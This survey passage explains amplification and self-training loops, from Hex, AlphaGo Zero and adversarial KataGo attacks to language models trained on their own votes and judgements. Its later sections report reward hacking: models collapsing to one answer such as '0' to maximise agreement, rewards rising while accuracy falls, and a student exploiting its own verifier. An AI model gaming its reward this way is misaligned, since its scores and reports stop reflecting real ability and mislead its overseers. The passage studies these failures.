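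Christiano's scheme relies on what he calls corrigibility, which roughly means that a model tries to help its users and keep them in control. A reader who defended the scheme against Armstrong explained that corrigibility is supposed to correct itself from round to round, because a helpful model would help its users find and repair its faults. If so, the desired behaviour is a stable fixed point of the map, and small deviations shrink. The reader added that this self-correction might be an illusion. Neither side had measurements, and whether deviations shrink depends on the slope of the map, which no one had estimated.

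### Möhn's experiments

*Announcing the Farlamp project* (2019) describes a plan by Richard Möhn, a software developer, to measure how failures pass from one round to the next. Christiano funded the project. Möhn would take the code from the toy experiments of Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, deliberately introduce failures into the overseer (the amplified student that supplies the training answers) and measure how often the trained student failed. He would then repeat the test with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. He wanted to find out whether a loop needs explicit reliability amplification.

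Training alone might sometimes lower the failure rate. If an overseer gives random wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer is still by far the most common one among similar questions. A student that learns through distillation to give the most likely answer could therefore fail less often than its overseer. Reinforcement learning offers similar protection. Suppose an overseer gives good actions a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, but swaps the two rewards at random 1% of the time. The average rewards become 0.99 and 0.01, so the student should still prefer the good action.

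Both arguments fail for systematic errors. If the overseer always gives the same wrong answer to a certain kind of question, that answer is the most common one in the training data. If the overseer always rewards a certain bad action, the student learns to take that action.

Möhn ran his first experiments with a very small model on easy tasks to find mistakes quickly. The student became more reliable than its overseer, which he found encouraging. The other results only confirmed that the code behaved as he expected, or were useless because of his own errors. The experiments show that distillation doesn't have to pass on every failure, but they are too small to show how far this would hold on harder tasks or over many rounds.

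The project ended before Möhn had adapted the code to reinforcement learning. His funding from Christiano ran out in January 2020, and two funds rejected Möhn's applications. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he wrote that his results hadn't been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he should have spent more time learning the basics of machine learning before trying to produce research.

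## Why did the loop work so well in board games, and where did it fall short?

The loop had its clearest success in board games. Programs that began with random moves beat the best human players after many rounds of search and training. Researchers could measure each new student by playing it against the others.

### Expert Iteration in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Anthony and colleagues used a 9 × 9 board. Each round of their loop has four steps:

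1. The student, a neural network, plays games against itself, and the program saves positions from them.
2. In each saved position, a search works out which moves are best.
3. A new network learns to predict the results of the search.
4. The new network guides the search in the next round.

The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which in its plain form plays thousands of simulated games from the current position. Each simulation first follows moves that have done well so far, then plays random moves until the game ends. The program adds the win or loss to the record of every move it followed, so later simulations try good moves more often. After 10,000 simulations, it plays the move it tried most often.

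Anthony and colleagues compared a network trained to predict the move the search chose with one trained to predict the share of visits each move received. Both networks failed to predict the search's choice in about 47% of positions, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the search divides its visits between them, so training on visit shares penalises the network less for confusing them than for missing a move that is clearly best.

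The first network learned from 100,000 positions. Training on three more batches of 100,000, taken from games the network itself played, as in DAgger, raised its rating by 120 Elo points. The network then won 87 of 162 games against the plain search it had learned from, even though it chose its moves without looking ahead.

Next, the network guided the search. In each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest score:

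wins/n + c√(log N / n) + 100p/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, p is the probability the network gives the move, and c is a constant. The first part is higher for moves that have led to wins, the second for moves with few visits, and the third for moves the network thinks are likely. For a move with p = 0.3, the third part is 15 after one visit but only 0.03 after 999, while the first part is never more than 1. The network's probabilities therefore guide the search early on, and simulation results can outweigh them later.

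Search guided by the network beat plain search in 97% of games, a difference of about 600 Elo points. Consulting the network halved the search speed, but this mattered little, since plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original. The network alone was about as strong as plain search, so distillation had lost almost nothing, and adding search to the network then gained about 600 points.

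The student improved in every later round, and results differed little between five training runs. Later students comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds. Anthony and colleagues also trained the network to predict which player would win from a given position. This made the search stronger, and the next students soon improved as well.

The final system played against MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. With 10,000 simulations each, the final system won 75.3% of games, and it still won 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. Its performance was still improving when training ended, so these results don't show where the loop would have leveled off.

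### How much AlphaGo Zero left undistilled

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's version of the loop. A single network predicts the best moves and the winner. The search uses the predicted winner to judge positions instead of playing random games. The network then learns from the search's visit counts and the actual winners of the games.

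The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. Strength rose smoothly, without the swings and forgetting that earlier research had suggested. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it won a match against AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero learned from a search that got stronger as its network improved, while the human games stayed the same.

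A new network had to pass a test before it could generate training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best one, both using 1,600 search simulations per move, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. A network of equal strength would pass by luck about 2% of the time. But a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points, so a network that was better by exactly that amount would fail about half the time. Training continued after a failure, so small improvements could add up until a network passed.

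The test compared the networks when each was using search, which is the right comparison because the next student learns from the search. The test may not have been essential, since Anthony and colleagues left it out because it would have taken too much computation and they found no need for it.

A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then rated the program with and without search:

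| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Even after training, search added 2,130 Elo points, which corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to one. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) puts top professionals at about 3,600 to 3,800, so the network alone was weaker than they were, and the program needed search to be superhuman.

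The 2,130 points overstate the amplification gain during training, because the rated program had five seconds per move and the training games allowed only 0.4 seconds. The network was still clearly much weaker than its teacher.

Better imitation would have helped. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games from the teacher and gave each the same search. A more modern design added over 600 Elo points. Predicting moves and winners with one network instead of two added about 600 more, though some of that gain came from faster computation.

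AlphaZero, the 2018 successor, learned chess and shogi as well as Go with the same method. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small program of this type for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Its network was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Training used 300 to 800 searches per move, so by the end of training amplification was adding roughly 800 to 1,270 points. Here too, most of the program's advantage over its own network still came from search.

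More search doesn't necessarily make up for poor imitation. Braun trained a smaller network to copy a larger one's predictions. The smaller network trailed by 176 Elo points when both used 25 searches per move, and by 258 when both used 250. The larger network benefited more from the extra search, even though the error bounds for lookahead suggest that deeper search brings a flawed network closer to perfect play. Braun warns that the exact gaps may not carry over to other programs, partly because the larger network was known to be poor at finishing off won games.

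### When search makes a policy worse

The loop depends on search choosing better moves than the network would alone. AlphaZero's search usually does, but *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can fail to when it has too few simulations to try every move.

In their example of the problem, the first two of three moves lose and have value 0, and the third wins and has value 1. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so picking at random in those proportions wins 20% of the time. A search that has time to test only two moves, and always tests the most probable ones, finds two losing moves, picks one of them and never wins. Training the network on the search's choices would make the winning move even less likely in the next round.

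AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities so that it doesn't test the same moves every time. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the noise can also make a network worse when it was already right.

To fix this, the program uses a different kind of noise. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability and tests the moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing moves at random, without repeats, in proportion to their probabilities. After testing them, the program raises each total by a bonus that increases with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest new total.

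Without the bonus, the program would play exactly as the network does when it picks at random. The bonus can only switch the choice to a move of equal or higher value. So if the search measures the moves' values correctly, it plays at least as well as the network on average, however few moves it tests. In the example, the two tested moves include the winning move about 49% of the time. With a large enough bonus, the program always plays the winning move when it is one of the two, which raises the win rate from 20% to about 49%.

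Danihelka and colleagues also changed what the network learns. Training on visit counts gives an unvisited move a target of zero, even though the search found no evidence against it. Their method fills in the network's own average value for untested moves, so they aren't penalized for being unvisited.

The repair was tested on MuZero, a version of AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules for its search. On a 9 × 9 Go board, the original MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the repaired version learned reliably with two. On the full 19 × 19 board with 400 simulations, the original worked well, and the repaired version matched or slightly exceeded it.

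A training round that is guaranteed not to make a program worse may still improve it very little. Braun tried to save computation by predicting which positions needed little search. The shortened searches agreed well with deeper ones, but programs trained on them fell 60 to 100 Elo points behind. One explanation is that the network already chose the right move in those positions, so it learned almost nothing from the search. Braun's final recipe instead searches every recorded position equally and raises the number of searches as training goes on.

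*MiniZero* (2023) also increases search as training proceeds, while keeping total computation fixed. In one schedule of 300 rounds, most rounds use a few simulations per move and the last ten use 200. This fits the theoretical result that errors in late rounds affect the final policy most.

### Where the curves level off

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The MoHex program can play perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could tell how far each model was from perfect play.

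Each model's rating followed an S-shaped curve, from random play through a steady climb to a plateau. Jones then took the best rating at each level of training computation, regardless of network size. During the climb, each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points on every board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for Connect Four and Pentago.

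If every round takes the same computation, going from one round to ten adds 500 Elo points, and going from ten to 100 adds another 500. Each round therefore adds fewer Elo points than the last, although the rating keeps rising. A single network does worse than this because its rating levels off, and further gains require a larger network.

Improvement in a board game can go no further than perfect play. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones's fastest model came close to that limit in just under three hours on one graphics card, so the loop that Anthony and colleagues stopped early can get nearly that far. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

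Jones also found that with ten times as much training, a model could keep its rating with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position. On a small board, then, longer training and larger networks can provide most of the benefit of search. Go is a much larger game, and AlphaGo Zero's network was still far weaker without search.

A plateau can therefore come from the game or from the network. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) points out that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved very little in the late stages of training. If the pattern from Connect Four and Pentago also holds for the larger games, networks up to 100 times larger would have become stronger in the same training time. It may not hold, because Go, chess and shogi have far more possible moves and different ways to win.

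To get past plateaus, Braun began training a larger network on the same games when a small network's rating with search levelled off. The larger network replaced the small one after beating it in two matches. Switching from a small to a medium network worked repeatedly. Switching again to a large network brought no clear gain, though that test was limited. In an earlier run, Braun also found that playing strength kept rising after the network had almost stopped improving at predicting moves in a fixed set of positions. Results on a fixed test can therefore plateau while the loop is still improving play.

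Another recent Go program, QZero, had not reached a plateau when *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* appeared. Its measure of progress was still rising almost linearly, which shows only that training had not gone on long enough to reach the limit.

### Blind spots that survived self-play

A program can be far stronger than any human on average and still lose to a simple trick. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed this with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which also learns by self-play and search. The researchers trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo.

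In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. This "cyclic attack" won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and could still win when KataGo examined 10 million. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it.

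Elo ratings can't show this weakness because, as Jones notes, they assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. The adversary breaks this pattern, since it plays badly by normal standards yet beats a program that would easily beat much better players.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried the simplest one, which was to start a small share of self-play games from positions that contained the attack. The new versions defended well against the original adversary, but a retrained adversary with a modified ring won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. Another won 56% against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two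 stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

The second defence was also a loop, with nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained to beat the new defender. With at least a little search, each defender usually beat every earlier adversary. But the final adversary still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 positions. The nine rounds gave partial protection, because attacks became harder to train when the defender searched more.

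Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings that differed in size, location and the stones inside. A human who understands the trick can defend against any of them about equally easily, but the networks seem to have learned each variation separately.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind language models. The cyclic attack beat that too, so the fault isn't specific to one type of network. They suspect self-play is the cause. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side exploits them and the game results don't correct them. Shared errors cause the same problem in voting. More search may not help either, since the search relies on the same network to judge whether the ring is safe.

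### Repeated distillation without search

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world by trial and error. The paper includes a small experiment on repeated distillation. The researchers trained one agent for 25 billion steps, then trained a new agent of the same size from scratch. For its first 4 billion steps, the new agent had the old agent's choices as additional training targets. It then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning.

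The second agent did much better than the first, even when the first trained for as long as both generations combined. A third agent, trained the same way with the second as its teacher, improved further but by less.

This loop improves its agents without search. The researchers suggest that an agent picks up bad internal representations early in training and has trouble getting rid of them, whereas a new agent with a competent teacher avoids them. If so, the first fresh start leaves less for later ones to fix, which would explain the smaller third gain. Three generations are too few to show where the improvement would end.

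### What games provide

The rules of a game are exact, so a search can follow any line of play without getting the next position wrong. Its errors come only from misjudging positions and from the lines it skips. MuZero shows that a program can search without the exact rules if it learns a good enough model of the game, but MuZero still learns that model from games played under the real rules.

The rules also determine with certainty who won, however wrong the network was about a position, and the next network learns from that result. Stopping games early to save computation can make the recorded result wrong. AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked lost, though it might still have won some of them. Silver and colleagues therefore played 10% of games to the end without resignation, and adjusted the resignation rule so that fewer than 5% of resignations were mistakes.

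Finally, the opponent improves along with the student. A player learns little from opponents it almost always beats or almost always loses to, and a student that plays itself always has an even match. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls this a natural curriculum, because the examples progress from easy to hard. AdA's developers, by contrast, had to build a separate system to pick tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. A theorem prover modelled on AlphaZero has exact rules and certain outcomes but no opponent, so it also needs another source of problems at the right level.

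## When can a model improve by judging its own answers?

Most questions don't come with clear rules for scoring an answer, as games do. Without an answer key or a checker, the student has to judge its own answers. This can work because recognising a good answer is sometimes easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku can take a lot of trial and error, but checking a completed grid only requires looking at each row, column and box.

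### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by filtering its own answers. The model writes many answers to each question, judges each one and keeps those it rates highly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. This gap is the gain from amplification when the model's own judgement is the only help.

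Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, and it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 40 right and 20 wrong, so the share that are right rises from 50% to 67%, a gap of 17 points. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero no matter how few it accepted. If it accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, the gap would be negative, and training on the kept answers would make the student worse.

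A very accurate model has little room to improve, so Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which is the gap divided by the share of answers that were wrong. In the example, filtering gains 17 of a possible 50 points, so the relative gap is about a third.

The experiments used models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights on GSM8K and MATH. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged every answer once. In one method, the judgement was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In others, the model wrote an assessment that ended in a score, or compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament. With nearly every method, the smallest models had no positive gap, even though they solved some of the problems. With written scores, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used to pretrain the model. Combining methods often increased the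 gap. One model with 1.5 billion weights had gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points with two methods used separately, and 7.7 points when it kept only answers that passed both.

When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger for stronger judges and smaller for stronger writers, because a strong writer's remaining errors are harder to spot. In a self-judging loop, the same model does both jobs, so as it gets better at writing answers, it also needs to get better at judging them to keep the gap from shrinking.

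On some tasks, no model improved much by filtering its own answers. The largest model answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, but filtering changed its accuracy by less than one point, and the smaller models gained no more. A model can recognise the right answer to a trivia question only if it knows the fact, and then it would probably have given that answer anyway.

Sudoku should be ideal for self-judging because its answers are easy to check in principle, but a model benefits only if it can do the checking. On small 4 × 4 puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of a model with 72 billion weights from 8.8% to 25.8%, while smaller models from the same family gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data contains plenty of checked mathematics but little checked sudoku.

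### Sharpening

In the example with 100 answers, the model accepts right answers twice as often as wrong ones, so filtering doubles the odds of a right answer. If its judgement stays the same and distillation loses nothing, the odds double in every round and accuracy approaches 100%. But on another question the model may accept a wrong answer twice as often as the right one, so the same process drives accuracy towards zero. The table shows both cases and the average for a test on which the model judges 70% of the questions well and 30% badly.

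| Round | Accuracy on well-judged questions | Accuracy on misjudged questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 57% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 66% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The student's average accuracy rises in every round, but its coverage falls. At the start, ten samples would almost certainly include a right answer to any of these questions. In the limit, they include one for only 70% of the questions.

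Song and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran the loop on GSM8K with four models. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace regardless of model size. Coverage rose when they drew few samples per question and fell when they drew many. They suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. Earlier work on models that reward their own answers also found that progress stopped after a few rounds.

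In the first round, two of the students scored higher than the filtered answers they had trained on. They had learned to write answers in the format the test required, which raised their scores but wasn't an improvement in reasoning.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of process sharpening. It shifts probability towards the responses that the model itself rates most highly. The rating can be as simple as the probability the model gives to the whole response. The paper attributes the gain to "hidden knowledge". A model's highest-rated responses are often its best, but finding them among all possible responses takes a lot of computation, which training does in advance. Sharpening adds no outside information, so it helps only on questions where the model's ratings agree with the truth.

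### The solver-verifier equations

The table assumes that the model's judgement never changes. Sun and colleagues let the student and its judgement improve together, at different rates. They measure both by uncertainty, which is low when the model gives an answer a high probability. Solver uncertainty, S, is the average for the model's ordinary answers. Verifier uncertainty, V, is the average for answers that the model selects, by scoring several of its own attempts, discarding those with low scores and taking the one with the highest probability per token. Their equations are

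dS/dt = −aE and dV/dt = −bE

Here t is training time and E is a driving force that depends on the gap, S − V. The numbers a and b determine how quickly the force lowers each uncertainty. If E equals the gap, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks at a rate of (a − b) times its current size, so it decays exponentially, in proportion to e^(−(a−b)t).

If S = 1.0, V = 0.7, a = 1 and b = 0.4, the initial gap is 0.3. For each unit the solver falls, the verifier falls by 0.4, so the gap closes by 0.6. The solver must fall by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 to close the gap, so both end at 0.5.

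| Time | Solver uncertainty | Verifier uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If b were zero, the verifier would stay at 0.7 and the solver would stop there too. The ratio b/a corresponds to the slope of the map in the fix/break model.

Sun and colleagues also allow the force to reach zero before the gap closes. For example, if E is the gap minus 0.06, the solver ends at 0.60 and the verifier at 0.54. Training then stalls even though the selected answers are still better than the ordinary ones.

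They ran the loop for ten passes over the training questions, mainly with small models from the Phi and Llama families on GSM8K and MATH, and also tried logic and programming problems. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty on both mathematics datasets, with two different scoring methods. On the training questions, Phi-4-mini's accuracy also rose, from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K, and Llama-3.2-3B made similar or larger gains.

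A good fit is only modest evidence for the equations, because an exponential curve with an adjustable start, speed and limit will fit most series of ten points that fall smoothly and level off. The equations also don't explain why the loop converges, because convergence follows from the assumption that a is greater than b. If a and b were equal, the gap would stay at 0.3 and both uncertainties would keep falling at a constant rate. If b were greater, the gap would widen and the uncertainties would fall faster and faster. Neither could go on forever, because uncertainty can't fall below zero.

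The assumption has some support. The gap narrowed in Sun and colleagues' own runs and almost vanished in those of Song and colleagues. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to agree with the majority of its own answers, then tested it on MATH problems outside the training set. The accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points, but the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers rose by only 2.6. When they trained the same model on true answers, single answers gained 26.2 points and the vote gained 9.9.

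But the gap can also close for a reason unrelated to correctness. If a model always writes the same answer, choosing among its answers changes nothing, so S and V are equal whether that answer is right or wrong. Any training that makes a model's answers more alike will therefore tend to narrow the gap.

The equations predict that a better verifier would raise the limit and that the timing of outside help hardly matters. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Final accuracy on MATH rose by an average of 1.2 points for one model and 3.4 for the other, but there was little or no benefit on GSM8K. The timing of the help, whether early, late or throughout, made a difference of at most 2.2 points.

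### Training on majority votes

A model can also choose its training targets without scoring anything, by treating its most common answer as correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training then makes answers that match the label more likely and the others less likely. At the next step, the labels come from the updated model's most common answers, so a run consists of many very small rounds.

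The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of the gain in mathematics may have come from learning to finish answers within the 3,072-token limit. A smaller model's average answer to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 during training. That model improved by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

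Before training, a majority vote among 64 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to each MATH-500 problem was right 66.4% of the time. After training, the model did better than this with a single answer, which is more than we would expect from sharpening alone. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the majority answer to a question never changes and training keeps making it more likely, the model ends up always giving that answer. If this happened on every question, the model's final accuracy would equal the accuracy of the first vote.

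He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 MATH problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own answers. Its preferred answer switched from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three. So training on a single question mostly strengthens the model's existing preference. The additional improvement in Zuo and colleagues' experiment must have come from learning across questions.

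Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label still gives many correct rewards. On AIME 2024, the first votes were right on 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. If 17 of 100 answers to a question give the same wrong number, 5 are right and 78 are scattered over other wrong numbers, the vote wrongly rewards the 17 and wrongly penalises the 5, but rightly penalises the other 78. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because every answer the vote rewards on this question is wrong.

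Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation. The model learns from a batch of questions at once, and they all change the same weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Contributions that point in the same direction add up, while unrelated errors mostly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. With 256 questions, a shared improvement adds up to 256 times one contribution, and unrelated errors to about 16 times. In their first batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

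They confirmed this by corrupting the rewards from true answers. Reversing a random 20% of the rewards left the average direction of the update unchanged. When they instead chose which 20% to reverse according to answer length, the update's agreement with the correct direction fell to 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they reversed 31% this way, the update pointed slightly the wrong way. A loop can therefore tolerate many wrong votes if the errors are unrelated, but far fewer if they follow a pattern.

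What a model learns from some questions can correct its votes on problems it never trained on. After 20 steps, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of 66 hard problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Training on true answers still helped more. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the model's 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes and to 84.5% after training on true answers. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model this way, and only briefly.

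### When the model learns to agree with itself

Longer runs expose the flaw in the reward, which a student can maximize by giving the same final answer every time, whether or not it is correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training on votes at first worked about as well as training on true answers. After further training on a large dataset, performance suddenly collapsed, and the model gave the same final answer whatever the question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly through a problem and then wrote "0" as its answer because that made agreement easy.

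Shared weights helped at first, but they probably make this collapse worse. A habit of answering "0" produces agreement on every question, so its effects add up across a batch just as those of a sound method do.

He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the training settings. Their model had 1.7 billion weights and trained on about 17,000 problems. Even with the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. In their runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Other self-assigned rewards failed differently. Rewarding the model for the total probability of its answer led to very short answers, because every additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

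Collapse is less likely with a small set of problems. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but saw it consistently with 512 or more. Once the model gives a single answer to each problem in a small set, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model stops learning before it finds one answer that earns the reward on every problem. Training on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the votes were wrong still improved performance on other competition problems.

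The outcome also depends on the starting model. In the experiments in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable during long training on votes. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. In a comparison of seven models, He and colleagues found that the models that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on true answers. They see a late collapse as a sign that the model's confidence was a good guide to correctness from the start.

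*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested several ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, which needed only 1% of the data. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and the model did about as well as one trained on the full set with true answers. Taking all the votes from the original model, so that the student couldn't change its own labels, also made training more stable without lowering performance.

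Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, found that votes from the original model pushed the student in the right direction much less than fresh votes did. The two results may be compatible, since Wilson and colleagues looked only at early training. Fresh votes could speed up learning at first but later make it easier for the student to drift into agreeing with itself.

Other remedies make agreement harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* also uses votes on a reworded version of each question. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the majority is strong, and also trains the model to avoid answers that are probably wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in a vote. First, a small sample may miss the model's most common answer, though more samples or more cautious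 updates can reduce the harm. Second, that answer may itself be wrong, and in general nothing inside the loop can reveal this, so the paper's method deals only with the sampling error. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

Judging can sometimes correct a wrong majority because, unlike voting, it lets a minority answer win. The method in *Beyond Majority Voting* groups a model's solutions by their final answer, takes one from each group and asks the model which is the most plausible. This produced more accurate labels than voting did.

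He and colleagues tried self-judging on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions take search to find but only arithmetic to check. They call the reward external because arithmetic has objectively right answers, but the verifier was internal because the student did the checking. The student's verdicts became less accurate around step 200 as it learned to exploit them, then recovered, while its true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, and self-judging worked with both of the checking prompts they tried. Without instruction tuning, it worked with only one.

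## Do rounds with an external verifier keep extending what a model can solve?

A model that trains against an answer key or a proof checker can't raise its reward just by agreeing with itself. The loop can still stall, because the verifier can only select correct solutions that the model has already written. For the model to keep solving new problems, each round of training has to make it able to solve some that it couldn't solve before.

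### Gains by round in STaR and ReST-EM

*STaR* used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. Its loop worked like the later PaLM 2 loop of Singh and colleagues, except that the model wrote only one solution per problem in each round. On addition problems, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter.

Eventually the model solved no new training problems from one round to the next, so the researchers gave it the correct answers to the ones it had failed. With these hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of one- to five-digit sums right, while a model trained to answer without showing its working got 76.3%.

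Hints added little to accuracy on the word problems in GSM8K. Over dozens of rounds, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% without hints and to 10.7% with them. Even with hints, the model never found a solution it could learn from for more than seven in ten training problems.

Singh and colleagues used a method called ReST-EM, drawing 32 solutions per MATH problem in each round. Most of the improvement on test problems came in the first round. The largest model reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. To test whether repeating the rounds mattered, they also drew three times as many solutions from the original model and trained once, which gave 40.3%. Repeating the loop therefore added only 1.6 points beyond the effect of the extra data.

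On a smaller set of 2,342 programming problems, the second round made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising linearly on both datasets, so the model was probably overfitting to them in the later rounds.

*Iterative Retry*, a small experiment with a 1.7-billion-weight model, shows a similar pattern. The model retried the MATH problems it had failed and trained on the retries that succeeded. Its score rose by 10.1 points in the first round and 4.4 in the second, then fell by 1.6 in the third. The experiment ran only once and the final drop is within the noise, but the gains clearly shrank. Over the first two rounds, the model's score without retries rose from about 38% to 52.5%, while its score with retries rose only from 53.2% to 60.3%, so the amplification gain fell from 15.2 points to 7.8.

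### Which problems supply training data

A problem's contribution depends on how often the model already solves it. Suppose the loop draws 64 independent samples per problem:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one correct sample | Chance of both correct and wrong samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 47% |
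| 99.99% | almost 100% | 0.6% |

In the first round, the model finds a solution to about 470 of every 1,000 problems that it solves in 1% of attempts, but to only about six of every 1,000 that it solves in 0.01% of attempts. Drawing four times as many samples raises the six to only about 25.

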